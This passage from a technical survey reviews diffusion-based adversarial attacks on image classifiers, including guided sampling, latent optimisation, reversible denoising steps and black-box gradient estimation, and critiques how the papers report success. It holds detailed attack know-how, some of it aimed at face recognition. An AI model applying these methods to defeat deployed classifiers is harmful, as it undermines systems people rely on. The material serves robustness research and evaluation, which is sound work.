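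Computing the average would take many complete sampling runs at every step, so ScoreAG replaces it with the victim's probability at a single image, the clean estimate. The victim then receives a denoised image and needs no retraining. But the clean estimate depends on $x_t$ through the diffusion network, so backpropagation has to pass through both networks, and also through the decoder if the model is a latent diffusion model.

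This approximation can be badly wrong early in the run, when the clean estimate is blurry. Suppose a noisy pixel is equally likely to turn out to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the victim assigns the label $c$ only to values between 0.4 and 0.6. The true probability of $c$ is zero, yet the clean estimate is 0.5, which the victim labels $c$. Collins and colleagues also use the clean estimate, and they omit the victim's gradient for the first 300 of the sampler's 1,000 time units.

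The practice varies even within one paper. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) uses the clean estimate when attacking face recognition models, on the grounds that they train on clean images. It takes the gradient at the noisy image when attacking ImageNet classifiers, although they also train on clean images.

### Making new images

Some guided attacks start from pure noise instead of an original image, so there is no perturbation to measure. These attacks produce unrestricted adversarial examples. The attacker uses the diffusion model to generate an image of class $y$ and succeeds if a person sees $y$ but the victim model predicts another class.

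*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao et al., 2023) describes its attack as the first to synthesise natural adversarial examples with a diffusion model. After each denoising step, the attack runs a short PGD attack on the partly denoised image, limiting the size of the change in proportion to that step's noise. The next denoising step removes the conspicuous part of the change but leaves some of its effect on the victim. On ImageNet, the attack uses 400 denoising steps with up to 25 PGD iterations each, or up to 10,000 gradient computations per image, although PGD stops as soon as the victim misclassifies the image.

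Because PGD takes signed steps, AdvDiffuser's push is not the term that Bayes' rule gives. Dai and colleagues argue that such steps disturb the sampling process and lower image quality. On ImageNet, their diffusion model had a Fréchet inception distance (FID, where lower is better) of 12.3 without any attack, 16.2 with AdvDiff and 26.8 with their own implementation of AdvDiffuser. However, AdvDiffuser is untargeted, while the 16.2 is for targeted AdvDiff. The untargeted version of AdvDiff, which pushes away from the correct label, scored 22.8, so most of the gap comes from the choice of objective.

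AdvDiff has two guidance terms. The first shifts the mean at each sampling step. The second, noise sampling guidance, acts between runs. The attacker computes the victim's gradient at the finished image, adds it to the starting noise and samples again, up to five times on ImageNet. This gradient has the advantage of being computed on a clean image. However, the derivation of the second term is weak because it assumes that the victim's log probability is linear all the way from the finished image to the starting noise, and the two have almost nothing in common. The term is better treated as a heuristic. Dai and colleagues find that the per-step term already gives high success rates without many repeats.

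ScoreAG can also synthesise images, and a larger scale makes the attack stronger but lowers image quality. On CIFAR-10, the wide residual network WRN-28-10 classified unguided synthetic images about as well as real ones. A scale of 0.125 cut its accuracy substantially, with a low FID. At a scale of 1, accuracy fell below the 10% expected from random guessing, but the images were visibly worse.

Collins and colleagues identify a different problem with plain guidance. Images made with and without it are nearly identical, and the difference looks like an ordinary small perturbation. They argue that this happens because such perturbations exist for almost every natural image. The diffusion model keeps the sample near natural images while the victim's gradient pulls it towards $c$, so the sample ends up with a tiny change that exploits peculiarities of that one network. They wanted images more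 like the photographs that classifiers get wrong without any attack, which often contain misleading context, such as a shark lying on sand.

Their method, NatADiff, averages the victim's outputs over several transformed copies of the clean estimate. Cropping, rotating or shifting an image tends to disrupt small perturbations, so the averaged gradient favours visible features. This alone did not produce the images they wanted, so they added a second text prompt that names both classes:

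$$\tilde n = n_\theta(x_t) + (1-\lambda)\,w\,v_y + \lambda\,r\,v_{y \text{ and } c}$$

Each $v$ is the difference between the noise predictions with and without a prompt, and $w$ and $r$ are guidance weights. The number $\lambda$, set to 0.2, controls how far the image moves from "burger" towards "banana and burger". The sampler also repeatedly adds noise back and denoises, so the diffusion model can repair damage from the guidance.

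When NatADiff targeted a similar class, it fooled its surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.3% of images, compared with 99.9% for AdvDiff-style guidance on the same diffusion model. NatADiff's images transferred much better, fooling ResNet-152 72.1% of the time compared with 44.3%, and ViT-H, a large vision transformer, 45.3% of the time compared with 29.7%.

But some of these transferred successes may have little to do with the attack. When Collins and colleagues used ViT-H as the surrogate and chose targets at random, AdvDiff's guidance fooled each of the eight other classifiers on 32% to 36% of images. Attacks that exploit a surrogate's peculiarities usually transfer better to similar networks than to different ones. We would expect a nearly constant rate if about a third of the synthetic images were poor or ambiguous pictures of their class. The clean error rate in the comparison, 5.7% on average,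 doesn't rule this out because it was measured on photographs. The error rate on unguided synthetic images would be a better baseline.

### Altering a given image

The alternative is to start with a photograph and keep its content. ScoreAG does this by adding a third term to the score. Kollovieh and colleagues model the given image $x^*$ as a Gaussian draw centred on the clean estimate, so the extra term is the gradient of

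$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|x^* - \hat{x}_0(x_t)\|^2$$

The sampler still starts from pure noise, but this term pulls the clean estimate towards the photograph while the victim's gradient pulls it towards the target class. Each term has its own scale. On CIFAR-10, raising the photograph term's scale from 16 to 64 reduced the median Euclidean distance to the original from 1.12 to 0.43, while the victim's remaining accuracy rose only from 0.10% to 0.34%.

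Two images can be close in this sense even if some pixels differ greatly. In one ImageNet example, the attack removed a small fish from a photograph of a tiger shark, and the classifier's prediction changed to hammerhead. The largest pixel change was 188 levels out of 255, but a person still sees the same shark.

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, reach almost the same sampler by another route. They treat an adversarial example as a random draw from a product of two distributions:

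$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid c)\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x^*)$$

The victim distribution $p_{\text{vic}}$ is high where the victim's loss for class $c$ is low, and the distance distribution $p_{\text{dis}}$ is high where $x$ resembles the original. If both are exponentials of a negative penalty, their product corresponds to the familiar attack that minimises a weighted sum of distance and loss. Using squared Euclidean distance then makes $p_{\text{dis}}$ a Gaussian centred on the original. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) later restates this formulation and notes that the choice of $p_{\text{dis}}$ implicitly defines the distance.

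This lets the attacker replace the Gaussian with a distribution that better reflects what people consider similar. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune a diffusion model on the single image under attack, so that it generates natural variations of that image. For handwritten digits, they also train a model on rotated, rescaled and distorted copies, which lets the attacker decide which changes count as preserving the meaning. The method requires a separate round of training for each image.

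Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the score of $p_{\text{adv}}$ has the same form as the score from Bayes' rule. Zhang and colleagues spread the victim term evenly over all $T$ denoising steps and evaluate it at the clean estimate. With a weight of $k$ on the victim's loss, each step's mean moves by $(k/T)\,\sigma^2 g$. For $T = 1{,}000$ and $k = 2{,}000$, the scale $k/T$ is 2, as in the one-pixel example.

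AdvDiffuser and ScoreAdv keep the original content with a mask instead. They compute a saliency map, which marks the regions that matter most to the victim's recognition of $y$, and blend at every step:

$$x_{t-1} = M \odot x^{ref}_{t-1} + (1 - M) \odot \tilde{x}_{t-1}$$

Here $x^{ref}_{t-1}$ is the photograph with the right amount of noise for that step, $\tilde{x}_{t-1}$ is the guided sample, and $M$ lies between 0 and 1 at each pixel. Where $M$ is 0.8, a reference value of 0.5 and a guided value of 0.1 give 0.42. The main object stays mostly intact, and most of the adversarial change is in the background. But because the mask comes from the victim model, it protects the regions that model relies on, which may not be the ones a person would look at.

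Huang and Tang's ScoreAdv computes its map with ScoreCAM, which uses the victim's outputs on masked images, while AdvDiffuser uses Grad-CAM, which needs gradients. Swapping Grad-CAM into ScoreAdv lowered its success rate on ResNet-50 from 97.6% to 92.6% and worsened its FID from 44.9 to 56.8. ScoreAdv otherwise closely follows AdvDiff, including in how it adjusts the starting noise between runs, but it adds the reference image.

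### Reported success and image quality

All these attacks work very well against the classifier that supplies the gradients. The table also gives image quality, measured by FID or LPIPS. LPIPS compares two images using a neural network's internal responses, and a lower score means they look more alike.

| Attack | Image | Dataset and classifier | Success | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffuser | New | CelebA faces, gender classifier trained to resist attacks | 99.1% | FID 8.4 |
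| AdvDiff | New | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 99.8% | FID 16.2 |
| ScoreAG | Altered | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImagenet, WRN-28-10 | Accuracy falls to 0% on all three | LPIPS 4.39, 4.28 and 109.11 |
| ScoreAdv | Blended with a reference | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 97.6% | FID 44.9, LPIPS 0.124 |
| NatADiff | New | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 99.3% | FID 51.4 |

The quality figures can't be used to rank the methods. FID depends on the number of images and on the real images used for comparison, and the papers use different datasets and diffusion models. The LPIPS values for ScoreAG and ScoreAdv are evidently on different scales. In the ScoreAG paper, LPIPS on CIFAR-10 was 4.39 for ScoreAG and 12.17 for a strong PGD variant with a budget of 8/255. Replacing squared error with LPIPS in the guidance reduced ScoreAG's value to 0.63.

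Success rates for the same attack also vary between papers. Huang and Tang measured 92.1% for AdvDiff on ResNet-50, while Dai and colleagues report 99.8%. For NatADiff's transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, Huang and Tang report 18.7%, while Collins and colleagues report 60.1% for random targets. Collins and colleagues count any wrong label as a success. Huang and Tang may count only the target class, which would explain part of the difference in the NatADiff results.

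### When the "wrong" label is right

A perturbation budget of 16/255 leaves little room to turn a picture of a burger into a picture of a banana. Guided sampling has no such limit, and it steers the image with the same gradient that classifier guidance uses to generate a target class. If the finished image shows a banana, the victim classifier is correct to label it "banana", so the attack has failed even though it is counted as a success in the success rate.

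The product-of-distributions view explains when this is likely. When Zhang and colleagues sampled from the victim distribution alone, an ordinary handwritten-digit classifier gave only vague digit shapes, while one trained to resist attacks gave clearly recognisable digits. A robust classifier relies more on features that people also use, so changing an image until the classifier labels it a 1 tends to make it look like a 1. Samples from the full product showed traces of both the original digit and the target. The objection is therefore strongest for attacks on robust classifiers, where high success rates look most impressive.

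Image-quality scores can't show whether an attack has changed an image's class. FID ignores labels, so if an attack swapped burgers and bananas, with every request for one producing a perfect image of the other, the FID would stay the same. LPIPS compares an altered image with its original, but it measures only how different they look.

People have to judge whether the images still show the requested class. Dai and colleagues asked 20 participants to pick out synthetic digits that no longer did. The participants flagged digits in 102 of 1,000 judgements for AdvDiff and 425 of 1,000 for an earlier attack that searches the input noise of a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator. These totals imply 50 images per attack, each judged by all 20 people. Even for AdvDiff, about a tenth of the judgements went against the attack, and the test used digits rather than the ImageNet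 photographs behind its headline result.

Kollovieh and colleagues ran a more careful study on CIFAR-10. Sixty people labelled 200 images, with the option to answer "other" or "don't know". The majority label matched the intended class for all of the real photographs, 94% of unguided synthetic images, 94% of altered photographs and 70% of adversarial synthetic images. The altered photographs usually kept their class even though the changes were on average 36% larger than the usual Euclidean limit.

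The 70% figure is harder to interpret because it rests on only 50 images, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. The researchers also kept only synthetic images that the classifier got wrong, which selects for bad pictures even if the guidance does no harm. A person who chose "don't know" did not see the target class either. The result still means that a success rate near 100% overstates how often this kind of synthesis works, but it doesn't mean that 30% of the images changed into another class.

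The 94% for altered photographs is also limited, presumably to attacks on an ordinary classifier, because the classifier in the human study got only 2% of those images right. Against a classifier trained to resist attacks, ScoreAG reduced accuracy to 47.7%, compared with 68.4% for the strong PGD variant. Kollovieh and colleagues take this as evidence that ScoreAG tests robustness more thoroughly. But some of the extra errors could come from images whose class really changed, which the study did not check.

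Attackers can reduce the risk by using no more guidance than necessary. AdvDiffuser stops its PGD iterations once the classifier mislabels the image, and ScoreAG raises its scale only after a failed attempt. For digits, Zhang and colleagues use a loss whose gradient is zero once the target class leads, whereas the usual cross-entropy loss would keep increasing the classifier's confidence in that class. Collins and colleagues kept NatADiff's $\lambda$ at 0.2 because higher values sometimes made the target class appear in the picture. They also acknowledge that their random-target attacks on ViT-H produced visible artefacts, which inflated the success rate. Choosing a similar class as the target avoids most of these artefacts, but the classifier then often confuses one dog breed with another, and few people could say which label is right.

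## Optimising one image through a diffusion model

Guided sampling pushes on the image at every denoising step. Another family of attacks leaves the sampler alone and treats it as a fixed function $S$ that turns an input $u$ into an image. The attacker searches for an input whose output fools the classifier:

$$u^* = \arg\max_{u}\; L\big(f(S(u)),\, y\big)$$

These attacks solve the same optimisation problem as PGD, but with a diffusion model between the variable being optimised and the classifier. Like PGD, they are instance-specific. The classifier receives a finished image at each iteration, so they avoid the trouble that guidance has with noisy inputs. The main design choice is whether to optimise the photograph's pixels, a noisy version of the photograph inside the diffusion model, or several of the sampler's intermediate states.

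### Optimising the pixels

Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, keep the pixels as the variable. In each iteration, their attack, Diff-PGD, adds a little noise to the current image $x^k$ and lets a diffusion model remove it. Defenders use the same procedure, known as purification, because the denoising tends to remove an adversarial perturbation along with the added noise. Diff-PGD measures the loss on the purified image $P(x^k)$ but applies the update to the unpurified one:

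$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\,\nabla_{x^k} L\big(f(P(x^{k})), y\big)\Big)$$

Xue and colleagues run 10 iterations with a step size of 2/255 and the usual perturbation budget of 16/255. Each purification uses only the last 3 steps of a 50-step sampler, since more noise would let the model replace more of the photograph's content. The loss needs no separate term for realism because the denoising keeps the image realistic.

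The two-pixel classifier from the background section illustrates the effect. It computes four times the first value minus three times the second, and here its output is "cat" if the total is above 100 and "dog" otherwise. A crude purifier replaces both pixels with their average. For the original values, 120 and 100, the total is 180 before purification and 110 after it, so the output is "cat" either way. PGD again ends at 104 and 116, with a total of 68, but the average is still 110, so purification restores the output "cat". Diff-PGD differentiates through the averaging and therefore darkens both pixels, to 104 and 84. Purification changes both values to 94, and the resulting total of 94 gives "dog".

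Diff-PGD returns two images, the final $x^k$ and its purified version. In the example, the unpurified pair totals 164, so only the purified image fools the classifier. The first pixel of the purified image also differs from the original by 26 levels, which exceeds the budget of 16. The projection in Diff-PGD limits only the unpurified image, so an attacker who uses the purified one is making an unrestricted adversarial example.

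With a purifier in front of ResNet-50, PGD's images fooled the classifier 35% of the time, compared with 88% for Diff-PGD's unpurified output and 72% for its purified output. The test favours Diff-PGD because Xue and colleagues had optimised its images against a weaker version of the same purification procedure. Diff-PGD's advantage was smaller on networks whose gradients were not used in the attack. With the purifier in front of ResNet-18, for example, PGD's images succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 36% for Diff-PGD's unpurified output and 37% for its purified output.

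### Optimising the inverted latent

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, optimise a noisy latent instead. Their attack, DiffAttack, uses the latent diffusion model Stable Diffusion. It inverts the photograph through 5 steps of a 20-step sampler to get a partly noisy latent $z_t$, then adjusts $z_t$ 30 times. Each time, it denoises the latent, decodes the result into an image $x'$ and computes three losses:

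$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -L(f(x'), y) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}} = \text{Var}(A) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}} = \|B - B_0\|_2^2$$

DiffAttack minimises $10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + 10{,}000\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}} + 100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}$. The weights are a poor guide to importance because the losses are on different scales.

The attack loss rewards misclassification by the surrogate. The transfer loss uses the variance of the diffusion model's cross-attention map $A$, which records how strongly each region of the image responds to the name of its correct class. If the values for four regions are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, their variance is 0.12. If all four are 0.3, the variance is zero, and the model no longer links the name to any particular region. Chen and colleagues reason that a model that can link words to objects is a kind of classifier,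 so an image that fools it should also fool other classifiers.

The structure loss uses self-attention maps, which record how strongly the regions of an image relate to one another. $B$ is the map for the altered latent and $B_0$ is the map for an untouched copy. The loss keeps the two close to preserve the image's layout.

The transfer loss had little effect. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the other ten classifiers averaged 70.0% accuracy when DiffAttack used neither a text prompt nor the transfer loss. Giving the diffusion model the class name as a prompt lowered this to 66.5%, and adding the transfer loss lowered it only to 65.4%.

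The number of inversion steps matters much more. With no other protection for the layout, increasing the steps from 5 to 10 raised the FID from 66.7 to 97.9, compared with 57.8 for the original photographs. Preserving the layout also weakens the attack. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, removing the structure controls cut the other classifiers' accuracy from 38.2% to 25.5% but raised the FID from 63.9 to 96.2. When Chen and colleagues confined the changes to the main object in the Inception-v3 setting, the other classifiers' accuracy rose from 65.4% to at least 73.3%, so changes to the background account for a good part of the attack's effect.

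In *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) invert the photograph all the way to the sampler's starting noise. Their attack, ACA, adds to the resulting latent $z_T$ a perturbation $\delta$ whose entries are each limited to a preset size. It maximises the surrogate's loss minus 0.1 times the mean squared difference from the original.

Such a deep inversion leaves small errors, which Stable Diffusion amplifies because it normally uses a classifier-free guidance weight of 7.5. ACA therefore first tunes the encoding of the empty prompt separately at each step until the sampler reproduces the photograph. The limit on $\delta$ still doesn't bound the change in the pixels.

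### Optimising several denoising states

In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that fidelity and attack strength conflict when an attack optimises them together, because damaging the picture is an easy way to fool the classifier. Their attack, APA, handles them in two stages. The first fine-tunes a small set of extra weights in the diffusion model on the one photograph under attack, using the usual noise-prediction loss, so that the model tends to reproduce that photograph even from a disturbed latent.

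The second stage optimises $z_T$, much as ACA does. In the last ten denoising steps, APA also adds a classifier gradient to the predicted noise, as in classifier guidance. To make the classifier's input cleaner, APA blends the clean estimate $\hat z_0$ with the original photograph's latent $z_0$:

$$z_{\text{in}} = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; z_0 + \big(1 - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\big)\, \hat{z}_0$$

The original makes up 60% of the blend when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, and 28% when it is 0.9216 and the clean estimate is more reliable.

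APA also averages each step's decoded clean estimate with the final image, randomly resizes and brightens the result, and uses the mean loss over all these versions. This discourages changes that work on only one exact image.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, optimising $z_T$ alone fooled the nine other classifiers on 48.3% of images on average. Adding only the step-by-step gradient raised this rate to 54.9%, and adding only the averaging raised it to 62.4%. Using both raised it to 75.3%, which is more than the sum of the two separate gains would give. A hierarchical attack from AAAI 2026 also optimises several denoising states.

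An attacker can also optimise the encoding of the text prompt instead of the latent. DiffAttack and APA both report that this changed the picture less but transferred worse. In APA, success on other classifiers was 62.1%, compared with 88.0% for the strongest latent version, while LPIPS improved from 0.23 to 0.09.

### The memory cost of exact gradients

To improve the starting latent, the attacker needs to know how a small change to it affects the loss at the end. The chain rule gives the answer as a product with one factor per denoising step:

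$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_T} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_0}\cdot\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_1}\cdot\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial z_2}\cdots\frac{\partial z_{T-1}}{\partial z_T}$$

Backpropagation works through the product from left to right. For each factor, it needs the activations, the intermediate values that the denoising network computed during that step. Standard software keeps all of them in memory until the backward pass, so a 20-step attack stores the activations from about 20 network evaluations. Guidance uses less memory because each of its gradients passes through at most one denoising step.

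Pan, Chen and colleagues (*IDATA*, 2026) observe that memory use grows about linearly with the number of steps, and that this has limited most attacks to a few steps. Their attack, IDATA, avoids this growth by making each step reversible. The table compares memory use and running time.

| Attack | Denoising steps | Gradient | Peak memory | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-PGD | 2 | Exact | About 18 GB | 8 s |
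| Diff-PGD | 3 | Exact | About 20 GB | 10 s |
| Diff-PGD | 3 | Constant approximation | About 4 GB | 5 s |
| DiffAttack | 5 | Exact | 14.1 GB | 29.9 s |
| IDATA without reversible steps | 20 | Exact | 37.9 GB | Not reported |
| IDATA | 20 | Exact | 13.1 GB | Not reported |

Only rows for the same attack are comparable, because the diffusion models and graphics cards differ between attacks. For scale, Chen and colleagues measured about 0.3 GB and 0.2 seconds for an ordinary pixel attack with momentum.

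ACA avoids computing the product of derivatives across the denoising steps. Chen and colleagues solve the noising formula for $z_0$, treat the noise as a constant and differentiate, which gives $\partial z_0/\partial z_t = 1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, or about 14.6 at the last noising step. This "skip gradient" replaces the product with one number. Pan and colleagues are therefore inexact when they list ACA among the attacks that backpropagate through several denoising steps.

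The derivation ignores how the predicted noise changes with the latent. If the data were standard Gaussian noise, the velocity function would be zero everywhere, the sampler would leave each value unchanged, and the true derivative would be 1. An error in the gradient's size does no harm, because ACA rescales the gradient and then keeps only its signs. But the shortcut can also get the direction wrong, because the true chain mixes information between different parts of the image and a single number cannot represent that mixing.

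Diff-PGD has a version with the same shortcut, which runs PGD with gradients taken at the purified image. It would fail on the two-pixel example because it would again darken one pixel and brighten the other, and the averaging would cancel the change. On real images, however, Xue and colleagues found that it fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images after 10 iterations. Purification with so little noise presumably leaves most of an image unchanged, so treating purification as a constant factor barely weakens the attack.

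The shortcut seems to weaken the attack more when the denoising path is long. Jiang and colleagues compared it with gradient checkpointing, which discards most activations in the forward pass and recomputes them in the backward pass. Success against the surrogate was above 99% with either method, but average success on the other nine classifiers was 75.3% with the shortcut and 88.0% with the exact gradient. The two versions also used different numbers of inversion steps, 50 and 10, so the gradient may not account for the whole difference.

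### Reversible steps

An attack can discard its intermediate states during the forward pass if it can reconstruct them exactly during the backward pass. An ordinary deterministic step, $z_{t-1} = a_t z_t + b_t\, n_\theta(z_t)$, doesn't allow this. The coefficients $a_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed, but recovering $z_t$ from $z_{t-1}$ requires the noise prediction $n_\theta(z_t)$, which depends on $z_t$ itself. Ordinary inversion uses the prediction at $z_{t-1}$ instead, so it is only approximate.

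Pan and colleagues adapt a solution from image editing. IDATA keeps two copies of the latent, $z^x$ and $z^y$, and updates each with a noise prediction made from the other:

$$u^x = a_t z_t^x + b_t\, n_\theta(z_t^y), \qquad u^y = a_t z_t^y + b_t\, n_\theta(u^x)$$

The second update uses $u^x$, which is still available afterwards. The attack can therefore undo the updates in the opposite order:

$$z_t^y = \frac{u^y - b_t\, n_\theta(u^x)}{a_t}, \qquad z_t^x = \frac{u^x - b_t\, n_\theta(z_t^y)}{a_t}$$

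For example, suppose both copies are 2, $a_t$ is 1, $b_t$ is −0.1, and the "network" squares its input. Then $u^x$ is 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6, and $u^y$ is 2 − 0.1 × 2.56 = 1.744. Reversing the step recovers the second copy, 1.744 + 0.256 = 2, and then the first, 1.6 + 0.4 = 2. Ordinary inversion from 1.6 would use the square of 1.6 and return 1.6 + 0.256 = 1.856.

After each pair of updates, IDATA mixes the two copies slightly, which keeps them from drifting apart:

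$$z_{t-1}^x = p\,u^x + (1-p)\,u^y, \qquad z_{t-1}^y = p\,u^y + (1-p)\,z_{t-1}^x$$

With $p$ set to 0.93, simple arithmetic also undoes this. During backpropagation, the attack works one step at a time, reconstructing the latents, recomputing the activations and taking the gradient, so its activation memory no longer depends on the number of steps.

In the ablation, reversible steps cut peak memory from 37.9 GB to 13.1 GB and hardly changed the average success rate on other classifiers, which was 67.1% without them and 67.3% with them. The comparison doesn't include gradient checkpointing, which could probably save almost as much memory. The latent of a 224 × 224 image has only 28 × 28 × 4 values, so storing one for each of 20 steps takes well under a megabyte. Activations use nearly all the memory, and checkpointing discards those too. The stronger reason to use reversible steps is that they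 recover the original photograph's latent exactly. However, they are slower, since each step calls the denoising network twice and the backward pass repeats those calls.

IDATA's other component restricts the perturbation to the latent's low-frequency part, roughly the averages of neighbouring values. In Pan and colleagues' ablation, this restriction lowered average success from 67.3% to 65.0% with reversible steps and from 67.1% to 64.4% without them, although they present it as a way to improve transfer. It did improve visual similarity, with LPIPS falling from 0.159 to 0.138 in the reversible version.

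Even with lower memory use, the attack can go only so deep into the diffusion process before the image changes too much. Pan and colleagues found that perturbing the latent at a noisier step generally helped the attack, but at step 24 of 50 the images exceeded the study's LPIPS limit of 0.14, so they settled on step 20.

### What the diffusion model contributes

Using a diffusion model is worthwhile only if it adds something that an attack requiring less computation lacks. Chen and colleagues tested this by removing the diffusion model from DiffAttack and optimising the pixels directly, with the same number of iterations and a budget of 16/255. For a fair comparison, they also dropped the transfer loss from the diffusion version. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the other classifiers' average accuracy was 74.5% without the diffusion model and 66.5% with it. The difference was much larger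 on four classifiers trained to resist attacks, at 68.0% without it and 46.9% with it.

Most of the gain on ordinary classifiers came from networks unlike the surrogate. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 75.1% on the vision transformer ViT-B, but only from 62.5% to 60.6% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network like the surrogate, Inception-v3. This fits the explanation that denoising removes fine noise tuned to one kind of network and leaves broader changes that affect more networks.

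But the test doesn't isolate the effect of what the diffusion model learned about images. Only the pixel version had a pixel budget, so the diffusion version could make larger changes. The pixel version was also a weak baseline. The same pixel attack with momentum lowered average accuracy to 60.6%, further than DiffAttack did, although its images had a worse FID of 80.5. Removing Stable Diffusion also removed both the denoiser and the autoencoder, so the test can't separate their effects.

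*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) suggests that the autoencoder matters a good deal. It optimises the latent of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder directly, without any denoising, and reports higher success rates than competing attacks. The decoder alone makes the perturbations smooth and mostly low-frequency. Some of the benefit that DiffAttack's developers attribute to denoising may therefore come from working in the compressed space. *Latent Transfer Attack* also averages over random image transformations, which improves transfer independently of the latent space.

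*AdvAD* (2024, extended in 2025) goes further and uses no trained image model at all, only the equations of the diffusion path. It mixes the photograph $x$ with one fixed sample of noise $n$, then runs the deterministic sampler with $n$ in place of a network's prediction. Since $n$ is exactly the noise in the image, the path leads straight back to $x$. To attack, it changes the noise by a small amount $d_t$ at each step, computed from the classifier's gradient. Writing $\rho_t$ for the noise-to-signal ratio $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, the sampler's steps add up to

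$$x^{adv} = x - \sum_t (\rho_t - \rho_{t-1})\, d_t$$

In AdvAD, the random noise cancels completely, leaving the original photograph plus a weighted sum of changes derived from classifier gradients, as in an iterative pixel attack whose step sizes follow the noise schedule. AdvAD can make very small perturbations this way, but it doesn't use a learned model of what images look like. Its success shows that the diffusion path can be useful without a diffusion model, but is not evidence that a learned prior helps.

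*Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) challenges Diff-PGD most directly, by testing whether it needs the diffusion model. It replaces the chain of denoising steps with a classifier trained on images at many noise levels, like those Dhariwal and Nichol built for guidance, and adds a new loss. No gradient has to pass through a denoiser, so the attack needs far less compute than Diff-PGD, and it also transfers better. The paper concludes that knowledge of noisy data matters more than the full diffusion process.

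That conclusion is plausible. Noise hides fine detail, so a classifier trained on noisy images has to rely on coarser features, which other networks are more likely to share. But the experiment changes both the surrogate and the loss, so the new loss could account for part of the improvement. Running ordinary PGD on the noise-trained classifier, without the new loss, would show how much the surrogate contributes on its own.

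## Why most of these attacks need gradients, and what can replace them

A pretrained diffusion model has learned what photographs look like and, if its training data had captions or labels, which words go with them. It has not learned which images a particular classifier misclassifies, so an attack must get that information elsewhere. Guided sampling and latent optimisation get it from gradients computed during the attack on each image. An attacker can also get it by querying the victim model, or build it into the diffusion model through training beforehand.

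### What a diffusion model cannot know

Suppose an image is a single number with the value 1, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.3. Classifier A mislabels values below 0.8, and classifier B mislabels values above 1.2. Lowering the value to 0.7 fools A and raising it to 1.3 fools B, but no permitted change fools both. An attacker who knows only what images look like has to guess which way to change the value. If they lower it with probability $p$, they fool A with probability at most $p$ and B with probability at most $1-p$, so their average success rate across the two classifiers is at most 50%. A better diffusion model can't raise this limit, because the images are the same whichever classifier is under attack. A single query at 0.7 would show the attacker which classifier they face.

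Real classifiers differ less than A and B because they learn from much the same photographs and labels. They therefore share some mistakes, so a blind change to an image can work better than this example suggests. A diffusion model trained with labels also contains an implicit classifier, which an attacker could use as a surrogate.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this on segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, in *A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation*. They trained a diffusion model on images together with their label maps. Their attack takes signed steps against the difference between the model's scores with and without the correct map, and uses no segmentation network. With a budget of 8/255, it cut the overlap between one network's predicted regions and the true ones from 0.716 to 0.520. PGD did about as well with gradients from a surrogate of a different design,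 cutting the overlap to 0.527. It did much better, cutting the overlap to 0.159, with gradients from a surrogate that shared the victim's design but was trained on different photographs.

Most attacks use gradients because they provide a lot of information for little computation. For a 224 by 224 colour image, one backward pass gives 150,528 slopes, one for each pixel value, and takes only a few times as much computation as a single prediction. A query that returns probabilities gives the attacker one useful number, the change in the probability they care about. If the victim model only accepts or rejects the image, a query gives one bit.

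### Whose gradients

Many papers say that an attack uses the "target model's" gradients. In white-box work, this means the victim's gradients, as when Collins and colleagues describe AdvDiff as using "the victim classifier gradient". In transfer work, it means a surrogate's gradients.

Chen and colleagues, who developed the diffusion attack Dual-Flow, don't clearly distinguish the victim's gradients from a surrogate's. They write that earlier diffusion attacks "all rely on iterative optimization using the target model's gradients", and elsewhere they call these the victim's gradients. This description fits some of their examples, such as AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff, but not DiffAttack, which was designed to transfer from a surrogate. They also use "victim" inconsistently, for an unseen classifier in their definition of the task and for the surrogate in their training algorithm.

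The claim is nearly right if "target model" includes surrogates, but "all" is still too strong. *Boosting Black-box Attack to Deep Neural Networks with Conditional Diffusion Models* (2023) had already trained a diffusion model in advance on pairs of clean and adversarial images.

Attacks that use the victim's gradient usually run the same algorithm as attacks that use a surrogate's. The guidance formula contains a classifier $f$, and the attacker can use any network they hold as $f$. If $f$ is the victim, its gradient describes the victim's own decision boundary. A surrogate's gradient helps only where the two networks make similar mistakes.

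### Replacing the gradient with probabilities

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, keep the guided sampler but estimate the missing gradient from the victim's output probabilities. (The "score" in the title means these probabilities.) Let $S(z)$ be the log probability of the strongest wrong class when the victim sees the image decoded from the latent $z$. The attack tries $q$ small random changes $u_k$, each scaled by $\eta$, and weights each one by how much it helped:

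$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q\,\eta}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\big[S(z+\eta u_k) - S(z)\big]\,u_k$$

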